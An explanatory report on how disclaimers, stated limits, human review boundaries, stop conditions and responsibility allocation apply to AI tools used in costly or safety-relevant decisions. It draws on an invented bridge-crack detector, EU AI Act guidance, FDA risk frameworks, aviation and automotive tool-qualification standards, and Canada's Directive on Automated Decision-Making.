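# Disclaimers, stop conditions and responsibility boundaries for AI tools used in costly or safety-relevant decisions

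## What disclaimers, review boundaries and stop conditions each do

People act on the output of artificial intelligence (AI) tools when a mistake could cost a great deal of money or endanger someone's life. For example, a radiologist may read a scan on which software has already marked a shadow, or a road engineer may send out a repair crew because a program found a crack in a photograph. None of these tools is always right, so the organisations that build and use them try to prevent wrong outputs from leading to harmful decisions. They use disclaimers, statements of what the tool can do, rules about which outputs a person must check, triggers that halt the tool, and agreements about who is responsible for the result.

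A single manual may contain all five, which makes them easy to confuse, but they do different jobs and one is a poor substitute for another. For example, a sentence telling the reader to consult an engineer does not ensure that the reader will.

### The parties, and an invented bridge tool

The developer builds the tool and puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses the tool in its own work, and the user is the person who reads an output and acts on it. An affected person is anyone who bears the consequences, such as a driver crossing the bridge.

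The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), its general law on AI, uses "provider" where these definitions use "developer". "Provider" also covers a company that has someone else develop a system and then sells it under its own name, according to the European Commission's *Article 3*, an official copy of the Act's definitions. A deployer can be an individual, so an engineer in a one-person practice is both deployer and user. The Act's final list of definitions doesn't include affected persons, but a negotiating text that Digital Policy Alert reproduces defined them as anyone subject to an AI system or otherwise affected by it.

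Suppose a developer sells a tool that reads photographs from bridge inspections and marks cracks. A road authority, the deployer, feeds it 10,000 photographs a year. (The tool is invented, and every figure about it is illustrative.) The authority has three uses in mind:

- Use A, sorting an archive: the tool files old photographs under "crack" or "no crack" so that staff can find them.
- Use B, ordering a repair: an engineer commissions work costing $2 million on the strength of the tool's reading.
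- Use C, deciding whether a bridge stays open: the reading settles whether traffic goes on crossing.

The software and its error rate may be the same in all three uses. In use A, a missed crack leaves a photograph in the wrong folder, which is easy to fix later. In use B, a false alarm can waste $2 million on sound concrete. In use C, a missed crack can kill people. Disclaimers, review boundaries and stop conditions therefore have to be chosen for each use, since the stakes can't be judged from the tool alone.

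### Disclaimers and stated limits

A disclaimer warns against relying on an output or denies liability for it. For example, "Results may contain errors; always consult a qualified engineer" is a warning, and "The developer accepts no liability for decisions based on this output" is a denial. Neither changes the output, and the people affected by the decision, such as drivers on a bridge, never see either. The warning lowers the risk only if it changes what the user does, which experiments have to test, and the denial works only as far as a court accepts it.

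Another weakness of a general warning is that it is the same for every reading. If the bridge tool misreads 200 of its 10,000 photographs (again an illustrative figure), the same warning appears beside those 200 readings and the 9,800 correct ones, so the engineer knows that some readings are wrong but not which ones.

A stated limit is a specific, checkable statement of the uses, inputs and conditions for which the tool has or has not been shown to work. The developer of the bridge tool might write that it tested the tool on concrete, in daylight, at distances up to three metres, for cracks at least 0.3 millimetres wide, and that it has no results for steel. An engineer holding a photograph of a steel girder can tell that this limit applies. A fair test of whether a sentence is a stated limit or a disclaimer is whether the user can work out if it covers a particular case.

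Stated limits depend on the intended use, meaning the purpose, users and setting for which the developer offers the tool. The AI Act's version of this term, "intended purpose", covers sales material as well as the manual and technical documentation, so a developer cannot safely advertise a use in the brochure and exclude it in the small print. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote those uses, and any limits should be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials. If the bridge tool's brochure showed a road authority closing a bridge on the tool's advice, a line in the contract excluding use C would have little effect.

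A stated limit does not prevent use outside it. The engineer can still feed in the steel girder, and the tool may return a confident "no crack". The AI Act calls such use "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. A developer who foresees it can build the limit into the software, so that the tool detects steel and declines to answer. Declining to answer a case and passing it to a person is called abstention. Even then, the limit covers only what somebody foresaw and tested for.

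### Review boundaries and automation bias

A review boundary separates outputs that people may act on directly from outputs that a person must check first. The road authority might let the archive sorting in use A run unchecked, and require an engineer to examine every photograph behind a decision in use C. The authority needs a boundary because checking everything takes a lot of time. At two minutes a photograph, 10,000 photographs take about 333 hours, or some eight working weeks.

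Unlike a disclaimer, a review boundary holds the output until a person has dealt with it. It doesn't ensure that the person really checks it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe "proper" human review in a related context, an exemption for systems that compare finished human decisions with earlier ones. Such review is meaningful and comprehensive, and the reviewer weighs the system's result together with the material behind the original decision. The system should also supply information about each discrepancy, not just flag it. An engineer who sees only the words "no crack" and a button marked "confirm" cannot carry out this kind of review.

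Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, is the main reason a review boundary can fail while appearing to work. A user may overlook a problem because the tool raised no alarm, or follow a false alarm despite other evidence. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 photographs show a serious crack, that the tool misses 10 of them, and that an engineer working alone would miss one crack in ten. If the engineer studies every photograph afresh, and the cracks the tool misses are no harder than others for a human to see, then on average one of those 10 gets past both. If the engineer accepts half of the tool's "no crack" readings without looking, the average rises to 5.5, made up of five cracks in the unseen photographs and half a crack in the ones the engineer studies. If the engineer accepts all of those readings, all 10 cracks get through, and the review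 adds expense and a signature without catching any of them. The assumption about difficulty is generous, since a crack hidden in shadow is hard for anyone to see. The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias in its provisions on human oversight.

### Stop conditions

A stop condition is a trigger, set in advance, that requires the tool or its users to halt. For the bridge tool, the trigger could be more than 5% of a day's photographs being blurred, or someone finding a single wide crack in a photograph the tool had passed as sound. Unlike abstention, which withholds one answer, a stop condition takes the tool out of use until someone has dealt with the cause.

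Fixing the trigger for a stop condition beforehand matters because, once a contractor is waiting and a bridge is full of commuters, people will always have a reason to put off stopping for another day.

Stopping a tool is safe only if somebody has worked out what happens next. A safe state is the condition in which a stopped system does no further harm, and it differs from use to use. If the tool stops sorting the archive, leaving the archive unsorted is safe enough. If it stops in use C and nobody else is looking at the photographs, the cracks keep growing unnoticed, so carrying on as before is not safe. The authority then has to choose between closing the bridge, which diverts ambulances along with all other traffic, and keeping it open under a weight limit until an engineer has inspected it. Either could be right for a given bridge.

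A stop condition also responds only to what someone thought to measure. If the tool mistakes a crack for a water stain in a sharp daylight photograph, no stop condition will trigger. A reviewer might catch the mistake, which is one reason to use both review and stop conditions.

### Responsibility boundaries

A responsibility boundary is the point where a duty passes from developer to deployer or from deployer to user. The developer of the bridge tool might be responsible for its accuracy within the stated limits, the road authority for the quality of the photographs and for keeping to the intended use, and the engineer for examining the photographs that require human review under the review boundary.

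Drawing the boundary exposes work that each party believes the other is doing, although it does not itself detect cracks. The developer may assume that the authority removes blurred photographs, while the authority assumes that the tool rejects them. Writing the two assumptions side by side makes the conflict clear, so someone can assign the job of screening the photographs.

A responsibility boundary fails when it assigns a duty to someone who lacks the time, information or authority to carry it out. The same problem arises within companies. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a code for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Under the code, each developer allocates four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and gives the people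 who hold them adequate staff, money, information and computing power. A contract between two firms can easily omit the requirement to provide these resources. It also settles matters only between those firms, not with outsiders such as the drivers on the bridge.

### Tools that advise and systems that act

An AI tool can advise a person, who reads its output before anything happens, or it can act directly. In Use C, the tool could recommend that the duty engineer close the bridge, or the authority could connect it to the traffic signals and let it turn them red. If the tool controls the signals, nobody will have time to read a disclaimer before the lights change. A review boundary then exists only if the authority builds a delay into the system, and much of the protection has to come from stop conditions. If the tool only makes a recommendation, the engineer decides whether to close the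 bridge, and the main concern is automation bias.

In practice, the line between advising and acting is blurred. An engineer who has to review forty recommendations in a morning may do little more than pass them on. The European Commission takes a similar view in its draft guidelines on Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Under the draft, a system that points an official to the relevant legal provisions does preparatory work, but one that makes a specific recommendation on the case plays a decisive role, even if a human makes the decision. The draft also treats a system built from several parts, including AI agents, as one system, so a developer could not split an acting system into advisory parts and call each of them harmless.

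The same draft classifies filing documents into fixed categories as a narrow procedural task, unless the system scores the material or judges how useful it is. Use A resembles this kind of filing, but its categories, "crack" and "no crack", are already judgements about the concrete. Once an engineer plans repairs by searching only the "crack" folder, the archive has become part of use B.

### The EU AI Act, and the difference between law, guidance and standards

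The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, describes four risk levels, from minimal risk up to nine prohibited practices such as social scoring. Most of the duties that matter for costly or dangerous decisions apply to high-risk systems, the level just below the prohibitions. These are either stand-alone systems for listed uses, in fields such as employment and critical infrastructure, or systems built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as surgical robots. The duties were to apply to stand-alone systems from August 2026 and to built-in systems from August 2027. An amending law of 8 July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The EU said this was because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up national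 authorities. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted to tie the dates to its own finding that the standards were ready, but Parliament and Council insisted on fixed dates.

The Act is law, so it binds developers and deployers, and authorities can penalise those who break it. Official guidance explains how an authority reads the law. The European Commission says in its draft guidelines that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Guidance is still useful because the Act's terms are broad. For instance, "safety components" in the operation of road traffic count as high-risk, but whether the bridge tool is one is debatable. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of worked examples, comes close to answering this. It lists a system that recognises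 heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk. A predictive-maintenance system is not high-risk if it is one precaution among several and the infrastructure can run safely without it. Use C resembles the heavy-object system, and use B, with other inspections still in place, resembles the maintenance system.

Some of the examples overlap. The high-risk cases include a system that detects anomalies in an electricity grid to support decisions about shutdowns, while the exempt cases include one that detects anomalies for a human operator to check. Many real products would fit both descriptions. The high-risk category also concerns health, safety and fundamental rights, so the risk of wasting $2 million on sound concrete is unlikely to make a tool high-risk. The parties have to look to their contract and other law for losses of that kind.

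A technical standard is a detailed specification written by a standards body, and following it is normally voluntary. Under EU law, once the Official Journal has published a reference to a "harmonised" standard, authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the corresponding legal requirements. A developer may comply by another route, but must then demonstrate compliance without that presumption. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, with updates to October 2026) describes delays in developing these standards. The Commission requested them from two European standards bodies in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that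 on 27 November the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are written.

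## Rating how much depends on an output

The stakes differ between the bridge tool's three uses, so the road authority needs a way to compare them before it decides how much to check each one. Most published rating schemes combine two factors, consequence and influence. Consequence is how bad the result would be if someone acted on a wrong output, including whether anyone could undo the harm. Influence is how much the decision depends on the output rather than other evidence. Some schemes also include the chance that someone will catch the error in time.

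This list leaves out accuracy because the rating determines how much proof of accuracy to ask for. If accuracy counted towards the rating, a developer could claim that its model is accurate, conclude that the use is low-risk, and skip the tests that would have checked the claim.

### The FDA's seven steps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, develops this idea in some detail in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), its guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The FDA received more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to its overview page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. The guidance came out as a draft in January 2025 and was still a draft on 24 August 2026, according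 to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Even a final version would only make recommendations, and companies could use other approaches.

The framework has seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model does and what other evidence bears on the question.
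3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's outputs are trustworthy in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that context.

In step 3, the company rates "model risk", which the FDA defines as the possibility that an output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. The name is slightly misleading because, in the FDA's words, this is "not risk intrinsic to the model". The company rates influence and consequence separately, then combines the ratings on a grid. Consequence covers how severe and how probable the harm from a wrong decision would be, regardless of the model's part in that decision.

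In the FDA's main example, a company is testing Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The data showed that some participants were at low risk, so the company proposes a model that predicts each person's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values. Participants rated low-risk would go home after dosing, and staff would monitor them as outpatients. Influence is high because the model's output would be the only basis for deciding who can go without inpatient monitoring. Consequence is also high because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction where nobody can treat it properly. The model risk is therefore high.

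The kind of model doesn't affect the rating, so a large neural network would get the same one as a formula with six inputs. If a doctor also assessed every participant independently, and the company sent home only those whom both the doctor and the model considered low-risk, the model's influence would fall. The consequence would stay the same, because a participant who has the reaction at home would be in just as much danger as before.

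In the FDA's other example, a manufacturer fills vials with an injectable drug, and an AI system examines images of every vial to check the fill level. A wrong volume can lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, which makes the influence low and the overall risk medium.

That medium rating is debatable, because a sample is much more likely to catch a fault that affects many items than a stray one. Suppose, as before, that the bridge tool misses 10 serious cracks in 10,000 photographs, and that an engineer re-examines 50 photographs chosen at random (all figures are illustrative). The chance that the 50 include any of the missed cracks is about 5% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). If a dirty lens had spoiled 1,000 of the photographs, the chance of including at least one of those would be over 99% (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). Spot checks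 therefore justify a lower influence rating for widespread faults, but do little to justify one for isolated faults.

If the evidence is too weak for the rating, under step 7 the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously or add development data, put controls in place, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the use. Adding other evidence lowers the rating without changing the model.

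The FDA sets no numerical thresholds for "high" or "low" and accepts that the rating takes expert judgement, which leaves room for wishful thinking. A company has an interest in a low rating, and a public body may too. Some US agencies, for example, have lowered the ratings of their own systems. The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the rating with it before they carry out the testing plan, which makes it harder to settle on a convenient answer.

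### Earlier standards for simulations

The FDA took the ideas of influence and consequence from engineering. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a standard, V&V 40 ("verification and validation"), on how far to trust computer models of medical devices, such as a model that predicts the stresses in an artificial hip. In a footnote to its draft, the FDA credits V&V 40 with the main concepts behind the draft's first three steps and notes that ASME developed the standard for physics-based models.

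Less carries over to steps 4 to 7. The stakes of a decision are the same whichever kind of model informs it, but the evidence needed to trust the model is different. A stress simulation rests on well-tested physical laws, so there is some reason to trust its result for a load that nobody has tried. A model that learned to recognise cracks from photographs has no such laws behind it, and good results on concrete reveal little about how well it will work on steel.

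NASA used the same pair of factors a decade before V&V 40, in its *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2008), also known as NASA-STD-7009. The agency wrote it after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers had used a model called Crater to assess the damage from a piece of foam, but the model was based on tests with debris hundreds of times smaller. Under the 2008 standard, a team considers how serious a wrong decision would be and how strongly the simulation influences it. The team separately scores the simulation's credibility on eight factors, including validation, the origin of the input data and the qualifications of the people involved. Because the two assessments are separate, a manager can see when a poorly tested simulation is supporting a grave decision, which a single combined score could hide.

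### The medical software matrix

Regulators of medical software arrived at a similar grid. In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national authorities, published *Software as a Medical Device*, usually known as N12. N12 sorts software by the seriousness of the patient's condition and by the role the software's information plays in care. Software that "treats or diagnoses" supplies information that someone acts on immediately or soon. Software that "drives clinical management" helps with treatment or diagnosis, or sorts patients by urgency. Software that "informs" offers background or options and triggers no immediate action.

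| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives management | Informs management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV is the highest. A program that analyses brain images to guide treatment of an acute stroke belongs there, because delay or error can kill or disable the patient. If the program only gave the stroke team background reading, it would be in Category II.

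The category falls by one for each step down in either factor, until it reaches I. Software that diagnoses a non-serious condition therefore shares category II with software that informs doctors about a critical one. Whether these deserve the same scrutiny is a value judgement, and a regulator accepts the grid's answer by adopting it. The category also depends heavily on how the developer describes the product. Changing "drives" to "informs" in the description can lower the category by one, even if doctors use the product in the same way.

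IMDRF has since published *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), known as N81, but this did not replace the grid. While preparing N81, IMDRF (2024) described it as separate from N12. N81 is a set of considerations for describing software and its risks. RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that IMDRF does not intend it as a checklist and advises revisiting the risk when the software changes. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) highlighted a passage in the draft on how software does harm by giving someone incorrect information, which leads that person to take the wrong follow-up action. The potential harm may therefore depend largely on the specific intended use, which is the basic argument for rating uses.

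A newer grid covers medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other content in response to open-ended requests. It appears in a discussion paper on which the FDA (2026) requested comments on 18 August. The grid rates devices by how severe the harm from relying on a wrong output would be and by how independently the software acts, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives several of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, although both outputs are only information. Among systems that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat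 ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

A scheme that rated only independence would underrate use B of the bridge tool. The software does nothing by itself, so its independence is low, but the engineer has no other evidence, so its influence is high.

The discussion paper is not even draft guidance. Covington points out that it does not specify how much scrutiny each region of the grid would receive, or how the grid relates to the three risk classes that already apply to US medical devices. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest US business federation, supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them.

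### The chance of catching an error

Consequence and influence leave out the chance of catching a wrong output before it causes harm. The FDA acknowledges in another footnote that some risk tools also include "detectability". The classic example is failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers score a fault's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores.

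Multiplying the scores can mislead. A deadly fault that is rare and easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, the same as a nuisance that is more common and harder to detect (2 × 4 × 5). The scores are rankings, so 10 does not mean twice as bad as 5, and their product has no clear meaning. It is safer to ask for less proof about the tool when errors are easy to detect, while still showing the severity separately.

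The car industry does roughly this for the software tools engineers use to build a vehicle's electronics, such as test programs and code generators. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of these electronics, engineers ask whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into a safety-related system or fail to detect one. If it could not, the tool gets tool confidence level 1 (TCL1). If it could, they ask how confident they are that the development process would prevent or detect the error. High confidence also gives TCL1, medium confidence gives TCL2, and anything less gives TCL3.

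TCL3 applies to the tools that need the most proof, so the numbering is easy to read backwards. A TCL1 tool needs no qualification, the formal process of showing that a tool is fit for its purpose. For the higher levels, engineers can point to the tool's record in earlier use, assess how its supplier developed it, validate it by testing, or show that the supplier followed a safety standard. The danger posed by the vehicle system affects which method they should choose. For the most dangerous systems, the standard favours validation and development to a safety standard over a good record in earlier use.

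In aviation, the corresponding documents are DO-178C, on software that flies in aircraft, and DO-330, on the tools that help to produce it. A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. DO-178C then assigns one of five tool qualification levels, and DO-330 sets out the work for each. Level 1 is the strictest:

| Effect if the aircraft software fails | Tool could insert an error | Tool could miss an error, and its results justify dropping other checks | Tool could only miss an error |
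|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Hazardous | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Minor | 4 | 5 | 5 |

A tool whose output people fully verify needs no qualification, even if it contributes to software that could bring down an aircraft. Compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions that a processor can run, usually need no qualification for this reason. The team tests the translated program itself, which should expose any errors the compiler introduced.

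The exemption depends on a check that covers every output, can reveal the kind of error in question, and does not rely on the tool. A tired engineer who confirms the bridge tool's readings with a click does not reliably meet any of these conditions, because of automation bias.

Some outputs are also much easier to check than others. When the bridge tool marks a crack, the engineer can check the marked spot in seconds. To check a "no crack" result, the engineer has to search the whole photograph, which is the work the tool was meant to save. An authority could therefore accept weak evidence that the tool's crack reports are reliable, provided someone looks at each one, and still require strong evidence for its "no crack" results.

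Who receives the output also matters. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that patients may recognise errors less readily than clinicians, so software for patients may warrant tighter controls. Innolitics reads the FDA's discussion paper as moving such software up the consequence axis. Rating the chance of catching an error separately from its consequences seems clearer, because passing the output to a nurse before the patient sees it makes an error easier to catch but doesn't make an uncaught error less severe.

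A rater using three factors can mistakenly count the same safeguard twice. The FDA treats the batch samples in its vial example as lowering the AI system's influence, while a car engineer might treat a similar test as improving detection. Either is reasonable, but lowering both scores for the same test counts it twice.

### Rating the bridge tool

The road authority can now rate its three uses of the tool. The ratings below are illustrative and assume that routine bridge inspections continue in use B.

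| Use | Consequence | Influence | Chance of catching an error in time | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sorting an archive | Low: staff can refile a photograph | High: the tool files alone | Low: nobody looks until the photograph is needed | Low |
| B: ordering a repair | Medium: up to $2 million wasted | High: the engineer has only the reading | Medium: the contractor may find sound concrete on arrival | Medium |
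| C: keeping a bridge open | High: a missed crack can kill | High: the reading settles the matter | Low: nobody else is looking | High |

In the FDA's vial example, high consequence and low influence made a medium risk. By symmetry, Use A, with low consequence and high influence, would also be medium. However, the FDA gives no worked example of this combination, and treating a misfiled photograph as seriously as an incorrectly filled vial would be excessive. The authority therefore rates any use with trivial consequences as low, however much influence the output has.

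For use B, the rating depends on the procedure around the tool. Suppose the tool prompts 20 repairs a year, 2 of them false alarms. If the engineer orders every repair on the reading alone, the authority wastes $4 million a year. If the engineer first visits each site, at $5,000 a visit, and the visits expose nine in ten false alarms, the expected waste falls to $400,000. The visits cost $100,000, which brings the total to $500,000. The authority could reasonably lower the rating even though the tool is no more accurate.

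In use B, a missed crack may grow until it threatens traffic, so the medium rating holds only while routine inspections would find it first. If the authority cancelled those inspections because the tool kept reporting sound concrete, use B would start to resemble use C. Similarly, under DO-178C, a tool used for the most critical software moves from level 5 to the stricter level 4 when developers use its results to justify dropping other checks.

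In use C, the authority could send an engineer to inspect each bridge independently of the tool. That would lower the rating to medium, by the reasoning in the vial example. The rating should not go lower, because a missed crack would still put lives at risk.

### Small errors that add up

The ratings so far treat each decision separately, which can hide harm that builds up over many decisions. If the tool misfiles 200 archive photographs a year at one authority, and each costs $50 to find and refile, the authority loses $10,000 a year, which hardly justifies a safety review. But 300 authorities using the tool would lose $3 million a year between them, even though each had correctly rated its own use as low.

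Errors that all go in the same direction cause a different problem, because they don't cancel out. If the tool files 100 photographs without cracks under "crack" and 100 with cracks under "no crack", the total in the "crack" folder is still right, but if all 200 errors are missed cracks, the total is 200 too low. A transport ministry that adds up the "crack" folder totals to set a national repair budget would then underfund repairs everywhere.

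The FDA's first step can handle this because the rating depends on how someone frames the question. "Which folder does this photograph belong in?" leads to a low rating, while "How much should the country spend on repairs?" leads to a higher one. The second question is the better one to use once the ministry relies on the totals. Software that advises patients whether to seek urgent care is a similar case. One unnecessary trip to an emergency department is usually a minor harm, but a tool that sends everybody there could overwhelm it. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA's discussion paper raises safety concerns about escalating too much as well as too little.

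### Tools with no fixed use

Every scheme described here starts from a defined use, which a general-purpose tool may not have. The same chatbot can draft a letter and answer a question about a cracked girder. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* examines this difficulty under EU medical device law and argues that the general abilities of language models conflict with the law's established approach to risk management, even after developers have specialised the models for medicine.

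Rating an AI tool by its worst conceivable use does little to distinguish it from other tools. Someone could ask almost any chatbot whether a bridge is safe, so almost every chatbot would receive the highest rating. Rating a tool only by the uses its developer advertises understates how much depends on its output.

Under the FDA's discussion paper, manufacturers would have to evaluate the finished medical device, not the foundation model (the general model on which they built it), as Covington explains. The company that decides on a use would therefore also rate it. By the same logic, a road authority that gives its engineers a general chatbot has to rate how they use it, because the chatbot's developer doesn't know about the authority's bridges. The authority can list the uses it expects, check what engineers actually ask, and rate again when the questions change. It can also have the chatbot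 decline questions about whether a bridge is safe if it cannot support that use.

A tool's use can shift even within one conversation. A patient may begin by asking what a medicine does and end by asking how much to take tonight. Arnold & Porter notes the FDA's concern that such exchanges can become more directive as they go on. Rating only the opening question would miss this change. Innolitics reports that the FDA would assess realistic conversations as a whole.

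### Advice that people always follow

The FDA's discussion paper gives little weight to labels such as "advisory", which a developer may use to argue that its tool has low influence because users are free to disagree. According to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even without words such as "recommend" or "should". Innolitics reports that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive.

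An output's wording only partly determines how much it influences decisions. A busy engineer may act on even a cautious "possible crack" every time. A deployer can try to measure this influence by observing what people do in response.

How often users agree with the tool is an obvious but poor measure of dependence, because the rate can be similar whether or not they catch its errors. Suppose the bridge tool makes 400 recommendations and 20 are wrong (illustrative figures again). A perfect engineer would reject those 20 and agree with the tool 95% of the time. If the real engineers overrule only 5 recommendations, 4 of them wrong, they agree almost 99% of the time, close to the perfect engineer's rate. But they have followed 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations, so the nominally advisory tool determined the decision in 80% of the cases where their judgement was supposed to matter.

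To calculate this figure, the authority needs to know which recommendations were wrong, so it has to investigate a sample thoroughly or slip in photographs of cracks it has already confirmed on site. In its drug guidance, the FDA similarly asks companies to test how the model and the person working with it perform together, not just the model alone. A deployer without such results should assume that people follow the advice, and rate the influence as high.

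## Matching the requirements to the rating

A rating has no effect until somebody attaches requirements to it. Without them, the road authority could rate use C of the bridge tool "high" and still run the tool exactly as it does for the archive. Canada's federal government has published a full set of such requirements in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which places each system on one of four levels. The level determines who reviews the system, who approves it and whether a human has to make the final decision.

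### What the Canadian directive covers

The directive took effect in April 2019. It applies when a federal department uses an automated system to make an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a benefit or a permit. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it also applies when a system only helps an official decide, so a department can't avoid the directive by calling its tool advisory. For example, the directive covers a system that gives an officer a score or summary during the decision process, and a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action.

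The rules apply to about 97 institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency or the armed forces. They might not cover the bridge tool even if a federal department ran it, because closing a bridge is not obviously a decision about one person's rights. The guide encourages departments to follow the directive voluntarily in such cases.

The directive is also weaker than a statute. The lawyer Nour Mabkhout (2026) explains in *Directive* that a Canadian directive is an internal rule without the force of law. Officials who ignore it risk administrative sanctions. It gives members of the public no rights of their own, though they can still challenge individual decisions in court.

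### How the scoring works

A department determines its level by completing a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The current version has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
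| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

A department can earn up to 77 points for mitigation through another 41 questions, which cover measures such as consulting outside groups, checking data quality and keeping an audit trail. If it earns at least 80% of these points, it deducts 15% from its risk score; otherwise it deducts nothing. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level: up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and above 75% is Level IV.

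The impact questions cover a decision's consequences in some detail, including how long they last and whether anyone can reverse them. But the scheme adds the scores from every area together, so a low score in one can offset a high score in another. A system with full marks for impact and decision and none for anything else would score 60, or 36%, which is only Level II. No real system would score zero on all the rest, but data carries more points than impact, and a tool that reads photographs of concrete would score little there because it handles no personal information. A sensible fix would be to make Level III the minimum for any use in which a wrong output could kill someone.

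### What each level requires

The Government of Canada last amended the directive on 24 June 2025, after a fourth review, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The requirements below come from its draft of those amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
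| Notice to the public | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Same as Level I | Notice also directs people to a published explanation of the system | Same as Level III |
| Human decision | System may decide alone; humans check quality and can override it | Same as Level I | A human reviews the output and makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Training | How to use the system and explain it in outline | Same as Level I | Technical aspects as well, repeated regularly | Same as Level III |
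| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

An assistant deputy minister is the senior official in charge of a programme, and a deputy head runs the whole department. The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers. At Level II and above, a department must also give a detailed explanation to anyone it refuses a benefit or service.

Most of the change in the requirements comes between Levels II and III, where a human has to start making the final decisions. Level IV adds a second expert and a higher approver, but staff handle each case as they do at Level III.

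The draft made the lowest level, Level I, stricter. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required no notice, training or special approval for a Level I system. For example, a tool for managing the workload of employment insurance claims scored 30 points, earned no deduction and was rated Level I, so the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for it list "none" for both peer review and notice. At the highest level, Level IV, the draft removed the 2023 requirement that departments have some means of verifying that staff had completed their training.

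The table specifies steps to take, but not how well the system has to perform. A department with a Level III system has to consult an expert, for example, but the table sets no limit on wrong refusals. Someone who had worked on the directive told a parliamentary hearing, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that people had looked for the standard they needed to meet and that nobody had developed one. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a submission from a group concerned with AI governance and safety, calls for mandatory safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Departments would have to show that the system performs well enough, not only that they had completed the required steps.

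### What the 15% deduction permits

Suppose a department builds a system to decide applications for a disability benefit, and the system scores 95 risk points (an illustrative figure). That is 56% of 169, which puts it at Level III, where a human has to make each final decision. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, it passes the 80% mark and can deduct 15% from the risk score. The score falls to 80.75, or 48%, which is Level II. The system may then refuse applicants without a human making the final decision, and an assistant deputy minister can approve the system instead of the deputy head. With 61 mitigation points, there would be no deduction and the system would stay at Level III.

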